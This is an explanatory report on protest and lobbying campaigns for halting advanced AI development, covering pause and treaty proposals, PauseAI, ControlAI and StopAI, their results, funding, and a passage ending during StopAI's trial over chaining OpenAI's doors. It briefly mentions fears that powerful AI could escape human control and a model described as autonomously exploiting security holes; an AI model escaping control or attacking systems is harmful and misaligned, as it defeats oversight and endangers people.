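# Protest movements and direct lobbying as routes to a halt in AI development

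## What an AI halt requires and who is campaigning for one

Since 2023 several campaign groups have tried to stop the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. They mainly fear that companies will build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, that nobody will be able to control it, and that human extinction could follow. Some, such as PauseAI and StopAI, organise citizens and hold protests. Others, such as ControlAI, brief lawmakers one at a time and ask them to take a public position. As of December 2026 no government has halted AI development, so the evidence on whether these methods work comes from smaller results.

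An AI halt is a binding stop to developing AI beyond some level of capability. Campaigners call it a pause, a moratorium or a prohibition. These terms overlap, but the proposals differ on what would stop and for how long.

### Pause, prohibition and treaty

The oldest version of a halt is a pause on frontier training, the long computation that produces the most capable models of the moment. The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

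PauseAI (2024) dropped the six-month period and asked for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An inspector cannot easily check whether a model is that powerful, so the proposed pause covers any model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP (single steps of arithmetic) to train, or that its developers can expect to exceed GPT-4's abilities. PauseAI also grants that controlling such AI may be impossible, in which case the pause would never end.

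A prohibition on superintelligence would instead target a kind of AI that does not yet exist, one that exceeds human ability across nearly all fields. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing it, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This appears to leave today's products alone, which probably makes it easier for politicians to endorse. But somebody has to decide in advance which research would lead to superintelligence.

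StopAI wants a permanent ban with a much lower threshold. It proposes that governments destroy every general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level, beginning with any trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and later lower the limit to 10¹² FLOP. An ordinary graphics card can do that much computation in under a second, so the final limit would rule out nearly all modern machine learning. Some proposals combine a ban with a pause. According to MeriTalk, a US news outlet covering government technology, the bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets federal safety rules.

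A treaty could contain either a pause or a prohibition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft. It proposed a global moratorium enforced by limiting the computing power used for training, and drew principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A much more detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

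That draft relies on hardware controls for enforcement. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could find existing chips and track new ones. The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The draft would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

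Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the computation that the 10²⁴ limit would allow. The limit is also a tenth of PauseAI's. As its backers propose to enforce it, a prohibition on a future technology would therefore stop training at scales that companies have already passed. In practice, it differs less from a pause than the slogans suggest.

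The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a looser design in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a conditional treaty under which countries would pause only once their AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Campaigners also disagree about who should start. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead. PauseAI Deutschland asks Germany to open negotiations with its EU partners and countries such as Britain in *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), a press release about a rally of some 90 people in Berlin on 1 November.

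### Why the demand goes to governments

Campaigners mostly do not expect any company or country to stop by itself. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* attributes this to race dynamics, because the company with the best model can charge far more for it and the leading country gains economic and strategic power. People inside the laboratories may understand the danger and still have strong reasons to keep going. Some stay in the race because they worry about who would win it without them. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes also attribute this motive to some policymakers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the rule elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would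 probably need a couple of years. On this view, a halt has to bind everyone at the frontier, and only states can impose that.

Arguments from PauseAI and StopAI are partial exceptions. PauseAI points out that Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for large training runs, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and that TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If any one of the three companies stopped, the whole industry would stop. But PauseAI's plan for stopping them includes lobbying the governments that have leverage over them. StopAI argues that a small group could stop development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres, but it also addresses its demands to governments. So both protest and lobbying have to end in state action.

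### The two routes

Direct lobbying means meeting lawmakers or officials in person to inform them and ask them to do something specific, such as sign a statement or table a bill. ControlAI is the clearest example. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as the most professionalised of the activist groups and notes that it does not organise demonstrations. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, the group also drafts legislation, and its US arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely under US tax law.

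Protest movements press politicians from outside, through numbers and publicity. This includes constituent pressure, in which voters write to, call and visit lawmakers to show them that an issue may affect votes. Most AI protests are legal gatherings with placards, but disruptive protests deliberately obstruct their target, often at the risk of arrest. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), by one of StopAI's organisers, announced a sit-in to block the entrance gate of OpenAI's office on 21 October 2024.

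In practice, groups mix these methods. ControlAI runs an online tool for contacting representatives, and on its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, it attributes its support among British lawmakers partly to thousands of messages from the public. PauseAI tells its volunteers that they can all become amateur lobbyists. Da Rui and Fournes write that the organisation sometimes briefs politicians itself, though they do not regard this as its core job. PauseAI US, a separate body with its own leadership, planned a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress for the same trip in April 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

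The groups differ mainly in what they think is missing. ControlAI starts from the observation that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or its risks. PauseAI's leaders think a lawmaker can hear the case, believe it, and still do nothing unless voters make action worthwhile. StopAI hopes civil disobedience will draw in a mass movement. Each group has a theory of change, an account of the steps by which its work should lead to its goal, and each theory could be right about some politicians and wrong about others.

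### How the campaigns began

The open letter came out on 29 March 2023, although the Future of Life Institute's page is dated 22 March. It gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but the laboratories kept training models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to sign. He wrote in TIME on the day the letter came out that a six-month pause was better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little.

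Two months later, on 30 May, a statement appeared that almost everyone in the field could accept. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes its single sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in AI, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The company heads could sign because the statement did not ask them to stop anything, but later campaigners could still show it to sceptical politicians.

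In the same month, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Its first action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. ControlAI, which grew out of the AI startup Conjecture, also dates from 2023. That autumn it hired a blimp to fly over the British government's AI Safety Summit. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded StopAI in 2024 because they wanted to break the law in protest and PauseAI would not allow it.

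In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for an open-ended ban on superintelligence, two and a half years after it had asked companies for a six-month pause. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported on 22 October that more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed the call, among them Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The total later passed 134,000 by the institute's count.

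### Five stages of result

Because nobody has achieved a halt, it helps to place each result on a scale.

1. **Contact.** A campaigner gets the case in front of a lawmaker. ControlAI counts more than 400 lawmakers briefed in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024.
2. **Public position.** A lawmaker becomes a signatory, someone who has publicly put their name to a campaign's statement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wrote on the news site PoliticsHome that he had joined more than 125 British parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's campaign.
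3. **Debate or bill.** The demand enters a legislature's business. Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, and, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains, private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law.
4. **Enacted law.** No country has passed a halt. The nearest example is ordinary regulation: in late 2023 ControlAI campaigned against exempting foundation models, the large general-purpose systems, from the European Union's AI Act, an effort that the group lists on the page for ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*.
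5. **International halt.** This has not happened for AI either. PauseAI's models are the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

The steps differ greatly in difficulty. A determined group can get more meetings mostly through its own effort, while passing a law requires a majority, usually a government's consent, and the defeat of whoever is lobbying against it. A large number of meetings is therefore weak evidence that a law will pass.

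The wording of a public position also matters. Sobel says the 125 parliamentarians recognise superintelligence as a security threat and support binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which falls short of a halt. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that just over 70 people signed a letter asking the prime minister to back Sobel's proposed ban.

### The attribution problem

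Attribution, or judging how much of a result would have happened without the campaign, is hard for any political movement. It is harder for AI campaigns because the technology itself has become more alarming since 2023. When the first open letter appeared, the most worrying model was GPT-4. By 2026 Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, could point to Claude Mythos, which the Spectator article *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* described as an Anthropic system able to find and exploit security holes in every major operating system without human help. A lawmaker who signs a statement in such a year may have had a briefing but has certainly also seen the news, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign mattered.

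The press coverage of the 2026 bills mostly supports the simpler explanation. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, placed the American and British bills in the context of growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders announced his bill on the day OpenAI released its Astra model. The timing does not rule out a campaign's influence, since somebody has to turn a general fear into a specific demand, but it does mean that a rise in attention after a campaign starts is weak evidence that the campaign caused it.

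Campaigns' own accounts should be read with this in mind. The page for ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists among the group's achievements a 2023 speech in which the British prime minister recognised AI as a major extinction risk. By then the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly said much the same, and the government was organising a summit on AI safety. ControlAI may have helped, but the prime minister could plausibly have given the speech anyway. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also claims to have "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords. That claim is easier to test, because a debate starts with one identifiable member who can say what prompted it. ControlAI's role in Sobel's bill is even easier to establish because the group wrote the text, though another MP might have brought a similar bill without it.

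*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the group's recruitment of parliamentarians with that of eight other British campaigns, accounting for staffing and the advantages each had at launch. The comparison can show whether ControlAI recruits unusually fast, but it is less able to show why, because a group whose subject is often in the news should recruit faster for the same effort.

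The campaigns are also connected. The Future of Life Institute, which organised both open letters, is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman. A member of parliament might hear from a ControlAI adviser and a PauseAI volunteer in the same month and be unable to tell which one influenced their views.

Da Rui and Fournes expect any breakthrough to follow a sudden event that briefly makes political change possible, and they argue that only a movement built beforehand could use that opportunity. If they are right, the event and the campaign would both be necessary, and dividing the credit between them would make little sense even with perfect records. The argument is also convenient for campaigners, because they can count any quiet year as preparation.

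A fairer test would compare lawmakers a group contacted with similar lawmakers who saw the same news but whom the group did not contact. Even then, lawmakers who agree to a meeting were probably already inclined to worry about AI. To remove that bias, a researcher would have to choose at random which lawmakers the group approached.

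## PauseAI and the attempt to organise voters

PauseAI is a federation of national volunteer groups, and its leaders think politicians will rarely act on AI risk until enough voters ask them to. Matilda da Rui, who works for PauseAI, and Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, explained this theory at length in mid-2026 while asking readers for money, so their account is partly a fundraising appeal. The account does not cover PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation.

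### A lawmaker who agrees and does nothing

Da Rui and Fournes begin with an imaginary meeting in Brussels, where an expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament (MEP). The MEP more or less accepts that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and that there is little time to prevent one, but she does nothing. Acting would set her against an industry whose money her government wants, and she would be taking a position before her colleagues, who prefer to wait and see whether it proves embarrassing. Her constituents do not write to her about AI, so she assumes they do not care much about it and returns to the issues they do write about.

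PauseAI then supposes that, for six months before the same briefing, the MEP has received steady signals that many of her constituents care about AI and will remember it at the next election. The expert's argument is no better, but she now has political support for acting on it. PauseAI criticises relying on briefings alone because they give a lawmaker reason to believe in the danger but no reason to take political risks to address it.

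Fournes compares this with his earlier career in quantitative finance. A fund manager who loses money when the whole market falls keeps most clients, but one who loses money alone goes broke. Fournes thinks politicians face a similar asymmetry, so those who privately worry about AI stay quiet until enough respectable people have spoken. On this view, a movement offers politicians votes and also makes it safer for them to speak.

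At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green MEP, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, since we have only the organisers' account of the conversation, and asking for more public support is also a polite way to put off activists. A volunteer in Australia heard something similar at his first meeting with a politician's aide, who told him that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office, although surveys showed that about four in five people were worried about it. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

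Other evidence counts against the claim that politicians act only under public pressure. More than 125 British parliamentarians have supported ControlAI's campaign, so many lawmakers do act after a briefing, though signing a statement is a small commitment. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, raised a stronger counterexample, the US government's ban on Anthropic's model Fable, which came without any visible public demand. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without a constituency. He claims more narrowly that a lasting international pause needs one, because it would constrain a powerful industry for years and one president can undo overnight what another did. He and da Rui also grant that countries agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without much public pressure, but they think AI is different because companies and governments have such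 strong reasons to continue.

PauseAI's website has a different emphasis, describing the core issue in politics as a lack of information and of emotional understanding, which is close to ControlAI's diagnosis. This is compatible with the view that politicians lack a political reason to act, and PauseAI also warns there that informed politicians might still refuse to slow down for economic or strategic reasons. But the two views suggest different uses of a volunteer's time. Explaining the danger to a politician makes sense if politicians are mainly ignorant, but if they mainly lack a political reason to act, it would be better to recruit ten more people to write to the same politician.

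### Five conditions and a triggering event

Da Rui and Fournes think five conditions have to hold before governments agree to a pause:

1. The public demand is visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing.
2. Elites, including scientists, broadly agree that pausing is the responsible position.
3. Several major powers have enough political will that staying out looks unattractive.
4. Governments have a technical and legal framework ready to use.
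5. Somebody can turn a triggering event into political action before the moment passes.

They say PauseAI can help with public demand, political will in several countries and the response to events. They leave expert agreement and treaty drafting mostly to scientists and policy organisations. The conditions are meant to build on each other so that a treaty is within reach when an opportunity comes. Visible public concern makes it safer for sympathetic leaders to act, and each country that adopts controls makes it harder for the others to hold out.

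The claim about political will in major powers looks weakest. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia by mid-2026 and leaves the United States to PauseAI US, so it has no chapters in the United States or China, the two countries whose agreement matters most. One prospective donor gave this as his main reason for not having donated. He guessed that a treaty would be about three times more likely to go through if it began with American policymakers than with Australian ones, but admitted that he had no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer replied that countries outside the rivalry can propose a compromise without either side appearing to surrender. That seems right, and a country such as Britain could convene the negotiations, as it convened the AI Safety Summit in 2023. But British voters have little influence over an American president and even less over the Chinese leadership.

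The idea of a triggering event comes from Mark and Paul Engler's book *This Is an Uprising* (2016). They use the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" for a sudden surge of participation, far beyond a movement's normal membership, that briefly makes seemingly impossible demands achievable. Da Rui and Fournes add that only a movement that already exists can use such a moment. By mid-2026 they had tried their own rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Volunteers said the message they received helped them explain the news to people they knew. Da Rui and Fournes report no political action that followed from it.

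A better test came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* follows Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who had put her university studies on hold and helped organise an emergency protest in response. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street that month after another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. On 21 November a PauseAI rally drew around 1,000 people, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026), compared with about 300 at a march that PauseAI co-organised in London in February.

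This is real growth, but it is far short of a whirlwind. Campaigners could reply that the event was too small, but the theory gives no way to tell in advance how large an event has to be, so they could say the same after any disappointing response. ControlAI had drafted the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in Britain that month, which suggests that having a legal text ready may matter as much in such a moment as having a crowd ready.

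### Ideas borrowed from the study of movements

PauseAI's leaders take their idea of what impresses politicians from the sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Social Movements, 1768–2004*, Tilly argued that movements try to display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Marchers show worthiness by looking sober and respectable, and unity by carrying the same banners or making the same demand. Organisers show numbers with headcounts and signatures. People show commitment by accepting hardship or risk, such as standing in the rain or facing arrest.

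Da Rui and Fournes use this to answer a common worry that a flood of clumsy letters from the public will not persuade anyone. They reply that experts can do the persuading, while the letters show how many voters care enough to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. They add that experienced volunteers can demonstrate worthiness by meeting politicians in person.

This is hard to reconcile with one of PauseAI's own tools. Activoice, which the group introduced after its change of leadership in December 2025, lets a supporter send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. That should increase the number of messages, but it removes most of the effort that was supposed to make each one meaningful. A politician's staff can probably tell 500 individually written letters from 500 emails sent through the same website. Experiments on voter contact could test whether they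 treat the two differently.

PauseAI sees its relationship with other groups through a second borrowed framework, which comes from Bill Moyer's Movement Action Plan. Moyer, an American activist and strategist, argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles. Citizens treat the cause as a normal thing to care about. Change agents organise those citizens and win over the majority. Reformers draft policy and brief politicians from inside institutions. Rebels force the issue into public view through defiance. Moyer thought movements stall when nobody fills one of the roles or when one crowds out the others.

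PauseAI wants to be the change agent in Moyer's scheme. Da Rui and Fournes cast ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as reformers. They place scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton among the citizens and credit them with starting the agreement among elites that a pause would need. They expect most readers to see PauseAI as a rebel because it holds protests, but insist that the protests are meant to show how large and serious its constituency is. They also refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. They call Moyer's scheme "a practitioner's heuristic, not a law", which seems fair. It gives a plausible reason to fund both briefings and organising, but donors cannot use it to decide which needs the next $100,000 more.

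The third idea is to grow by having each organiser train others, who can then train more, rather than by relying on central staff. Da Rui and Fournes trace the approach to Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement this way. In Germany, a volunteer who manages local groups full-time helps plan a new group's first event and travels to the city to help with leaflets and publicity. The group then joins a monthly call and receives topics for its meetings, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if the leader drops out.

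Fairly good research favours recruiting through friendships over advertising. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign in 1964 to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but having friends who were going and experience of organising best distinguished those who went from those who withdrew. Damon Centola, who studies how behaviour spreads, found that people usually take up risky or demanding behaviour only after several trusted contacts have done so. Neither finding shows that a network built this way can become large within the two to three years that PauseAI thinks it has. Fournes says he is more than 80% confident that with ten times the money PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years.

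### Money and chapters

PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 between its founding in May 2023 and mid-2026, or roughly $200,000 a year. Fournes says that the Future of Life Institute spent about $17 million in 2024 alone and that ControlAI's budget is around ten times PauseAI's. PauseAI built more than 15 national groups on its budget. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and it was already receiving more newcomers than it could absorb. The French chapter is the strongest, with more than a hundred paying members, its own paid staff and ten local groups started since December 2025.

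Until the end of 2025, a loose leadership team of about twenty people ran PauseAI, largely through a Discord chat server. A small paid team has replaced that group, and Joep Meindertsma, the founder, now chairs the board. Chapters choose their own activities but must accept a shared mission, public positions and a code of conduct. The central organisation licenses the PauseAI name to them and can withdraw the licence.

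The new structure was short of money from the start. Da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's funds would last only until October 2026. They asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand faster and run paid campaigns. The $1 million plan included a policy director, a post PauseAI had already advertised in 2025. The British chapter was in a worse position. According to *One Year of PauseAI UK*, the central organisation could fund it only until the end of June 2026. In an appeal for core funding, PauseAI UK said its reserves would cover around three months of minimal spending.

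PauseAI was still active after October. The German chapter held its Berlin rally on 1 November, and the French chapter called a march from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one for 14 November, as Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*. The rally of around 1,000 people followed a week later. But chapters increasingly raise their own money, and the French one could already support itself, so their activity is weak evidence about the central team's finances. It is unclear whether that team found a new grant, cut its spending or lived on small donations. Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* on 25 November that grassroots groups were still very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and that more money would be useful within weeks rather than months.

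### Meetings, emails and a conference

Nearly all the figures for PauseAI's results come from PauseAI itself, and most of the results belong to the first stage, contact. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 of the Bundestag's 630 members, according to da Rui and Fournes. ControlAI does the same kind of work. Such briefings are a sideline for PauseAI, but they are among its clearest achievements with politicians.

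The email campaigns are closer to the theory. The first one that PauseAI coordinated across borders concerned an AI summit in India in early 2026. Twelve chapters took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Even 7,000 emails would average only 500 per country, spread over many politicians. A second campaign used fear of unemployment to introduce the subject of extinction. Its French branch reported more than 1,000 emails, demonstrations in three cities and coverage in *Le Monde*. Da Rui and Fournes do not report how politicians replied, and in mid-2026 PauseAI was still setting up a system to record responses. It therefore cannot show that the emails changed anyone's position.

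In Brussels, PauseAI trained about eighty volunteers from fifteen countries and then held a public conference in the European Parliament. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech MEP, co-hosted it, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gave the main speech. Eight MEPs attended. Within weeks, attendees founded a Belgian chapter and started a group of lawyers to look into suing governments for negligence over AI risk.

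Da Rui and Fournes also say the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to propose extending the Act's code of practice towards conditional limits on developing AI beyond certain capabilities. But in *One Year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's director, Joseph Miller, recalls Benifei arguing that the code could cover the use of AI inside the companies that build it. He may have said both. Conditional limits on development would be a step towards a halt, while rules for internal use would be ordinary regulation. A remark at a conference is at most a public position, and Benifei had been working on AI law for years before PauseAI invited him.

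PauseAI has a few other results at the stage of public positions. The French chapter collected AI safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections, which made the national press, although town councils have no power over frontier AI. In Germany, 152 professors signed a statement asking the government to support "red lines", meaning things that no AI should be allowed to do. Professors can help build agreement among experts, but their signatures do not count on this scale because they are not lawmakers.

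### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI's best-known result is an open letter that its British chapter wrote in August 2025 to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In 2024 Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by AI companies about testing and openness. PauseAI accused DeepMind of breaking them when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. In June 2025, outside DeepMind's London office, PauseAI held its biggest protest up to that time. PauseAI says 60 politicians from more than ten parties supported the letter.

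TIME broke the story and established that DeepMind had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Da Rui and Fournes mention this sequence without quite claiming that the letter caused it. The order of events fits, and Google changed exactly the practice that the article had exposed. But there are other plausible reasons for the change. The institute would have wanted to test a more capable model anyway, and the two sides may have been discussing access before August. Two releases are also too few to establish a change in policy. Stronger evidence would be testimony from someone at Google or the institute about whether the letter came up when they arranged the tests, but PauseAI cites none. Timing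 alone can't show that the letter caused the change, so the letter is best described as a possible influence of unknown size.

Even if the letter deserves full credit, it would only have made a company keep a promise about testing, and it did not slow development. The politicians who signed took a public position on DeepMind's conduct, which is much easier to endorse than a pause. Da Rui and Fournes also do not say how many of them signed because constituents had asked, so the letter does little to test the idea that pressure from voters is what the campaign for a pause has lacked.

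The letter may have helped to bring about a debate on AI safety in December 2025. MPs held it in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where they discuss issues without a binding vote. Miller writes that PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped to organise it, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed the letter spoke. The group's role should be fairly easy to check, because the MP who applied for the debate would know where the idea came from. No PauseAI campaign has yet led to a law that restricts AI development.

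### Objections to building a movement

Critics doubt that public opinion has much influence over a decision like this. PauseAI answers that organised voters change what politicians are willing to do. Its record hardly tests this yet, because the emails were few and PauseAI did not track the replies. Some evidence suggests that small efforts lead to contact with politicians. A volunteer in Tasmania wrote a single letter to an MP and was offered a meeting. But this may only be possible because so few people write about AI, and a meeting is much easier to get than a vote. The CeSIA commenter suggested that opinion polls might already put some of this pressure on legislators and election candidates, though polls matter less to civil servants. A PauseAI organiser mostly agreed, but thought a big enough movement would influence civil servants too.

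A related doubt is whether anyone can build a large enough movement in time. PauseAI points out that it has grown from a handful of people at its first protest to its present size on very little money. Miller reports that attendance at the British protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and one of his hopeful scenarios ends with a million people marching in Westminster. Starting from 1,000 people, reaching a million at that rate would take ten doublings, or nearly six years. He expects a serious AI accident to speed up this growth, so the plan depends heavily on an event PauseAI does not control.

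PauseAI's own experience lends most support to the objection that a mass movement will drift, become partisan or turn into a general campaign against AI. A founder of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Someone who attended the London march in February wrote that PauseAI's speaker did not mention extinction. The attendee also disputed da Rui and Fournes' claim that, in a discussion after the march, participants who had come because of present-day harms arrived at the demand for a pause "of their own accord". According to the attendee, nobody changed their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march.

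Da Rui and Fournes list warning signs of this danger, such as supporters describing themselves as opponents of technology, and rely on the shared documents, the revocable licence and a strictly non-partisan approach to keep chapters in line. These measures can control what a chapter publishes, but they have much less influence on what new members care about or what politicians do with the resulting pressure. Critics in the discussion of the statement feared that companies would turn a vague public demand for regulation into rules that protect their own position. Da Rui replied that a precise demand is harder to distort, which is a good argument for putting the pause in the group's name. But the name also causes a problem, because most people, as commenters pointed out, will not distinguish between PauseAI and PauseAI US, and the licence gives PauseAI no control over an independent organisation.

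Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks these fears are exaggerated. She thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, and that stopping too much AI would do far less harm than stopping too little. The CeSIA commenter argued that a public movement about AI is coming anyway, perhaps over jobs or copyright, so it is better to have one that cares about catastrophe. If that is right, some drift is worth accepting, but PauseAI will also have to compete for the same worried people with groups whose demands are more immediate.

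Finally, many people think a pause is unachievable. Da Rui and Fournes call this belief self-fulfilling, because people who think nobody can stop the race do not try. They add that an organised constituency would help any serious safety policy, and that they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. The second reply is reasonable, but it makes the strategy harder to judge, since PauseAI could then count almost any new AI regulation as a success. So far, no government has opened negotiations on a pause. The same Australian founder, who teaches maths and began writing to politicians in early 2025, had an initial gut feeling that a pause treaty had about a 15% chance. Recent events have raised his estimate, but it is still nowhere near 50%.

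## StopAI and the blockade of OpenAI's offices

StopAI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, split from PauseAI over its ban on lawbreaking. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out". StopAI has always been small. According to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, most of its members once lived together in a house in West Oakland.

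### A plan that depends on arrests

StopAI wants its ban to be permanent because it thinks no experiment can show that AI smarter than humans will stay safe forever, so no amount of safety research could justify building it. Its less familiar demands also leave politicians little room for compromise. Governments would disband companies that exist to build general-purpose AI and destroy all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The United States would create an agency to protect people from AI, staffed only by experts who believe that controlling a smarter-than-human AI is impossible.

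StopAI thinks it can win if 3.5% of the population joins peaceful protests. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to overthrow governments, and StopAI grants that it is only meant to show how powerful peaceful protest can be. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people. StopAI plans to win there first, because the leading companies are American, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their governments if those governments will not listen. But Scher and colleagues estimate the American lead at six months, which leaves very little time to build a mass movement in China.

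Blockades are supposed to start this growth. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, by a StopAI organiser, set out the plan in October 2024. Protesters would block the gate, let the police arrest them, and return after each release until a judge kept them in custody. The blockade would draw attention to OpenAI's conduct, and the repeated arrests would show how serious the protesters were. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that someone broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm, which would let them present the danger to a jury.

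The organiser also hoped that an acquittal would leave StopAI free to keep blocking OpenAI's doors. This was never likely, because one jury's acquittal does not bind other courts and the police could still have removed the protesters each time.

StopAI's main evidence that barricades work is Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and company entrances. StopAI says the group ended new oil and gas licences in Britain with the support of far less than 1% of the population. But the Labour Party had promised to end new licences before it won the 2024 election, and StopAI gives no evidence that roadblocks were the reason for the promise.

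### The blockade and the trial

StopAI blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. The case that reached a jury concerned the blockade on 22 February 2025, when Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Kirchner used a bullhorn to invite onlookers to join. Several protesters then sat down in front of the doors, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years.

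OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have delayed much work.

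Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. She, Reichstadter and Kirchner did not deny blocking the doors. They told KQED that they were going to trial to raise awareness of their cause.

The defendants also tried to make Sam Altman testify. In November 2025 an investigator working for their defence walked onto a San Francisco stage where Altman was appearing with a basketball coach and served him with a subpoena. The incident made national headlines, but the court quashed the subpoena the next month.

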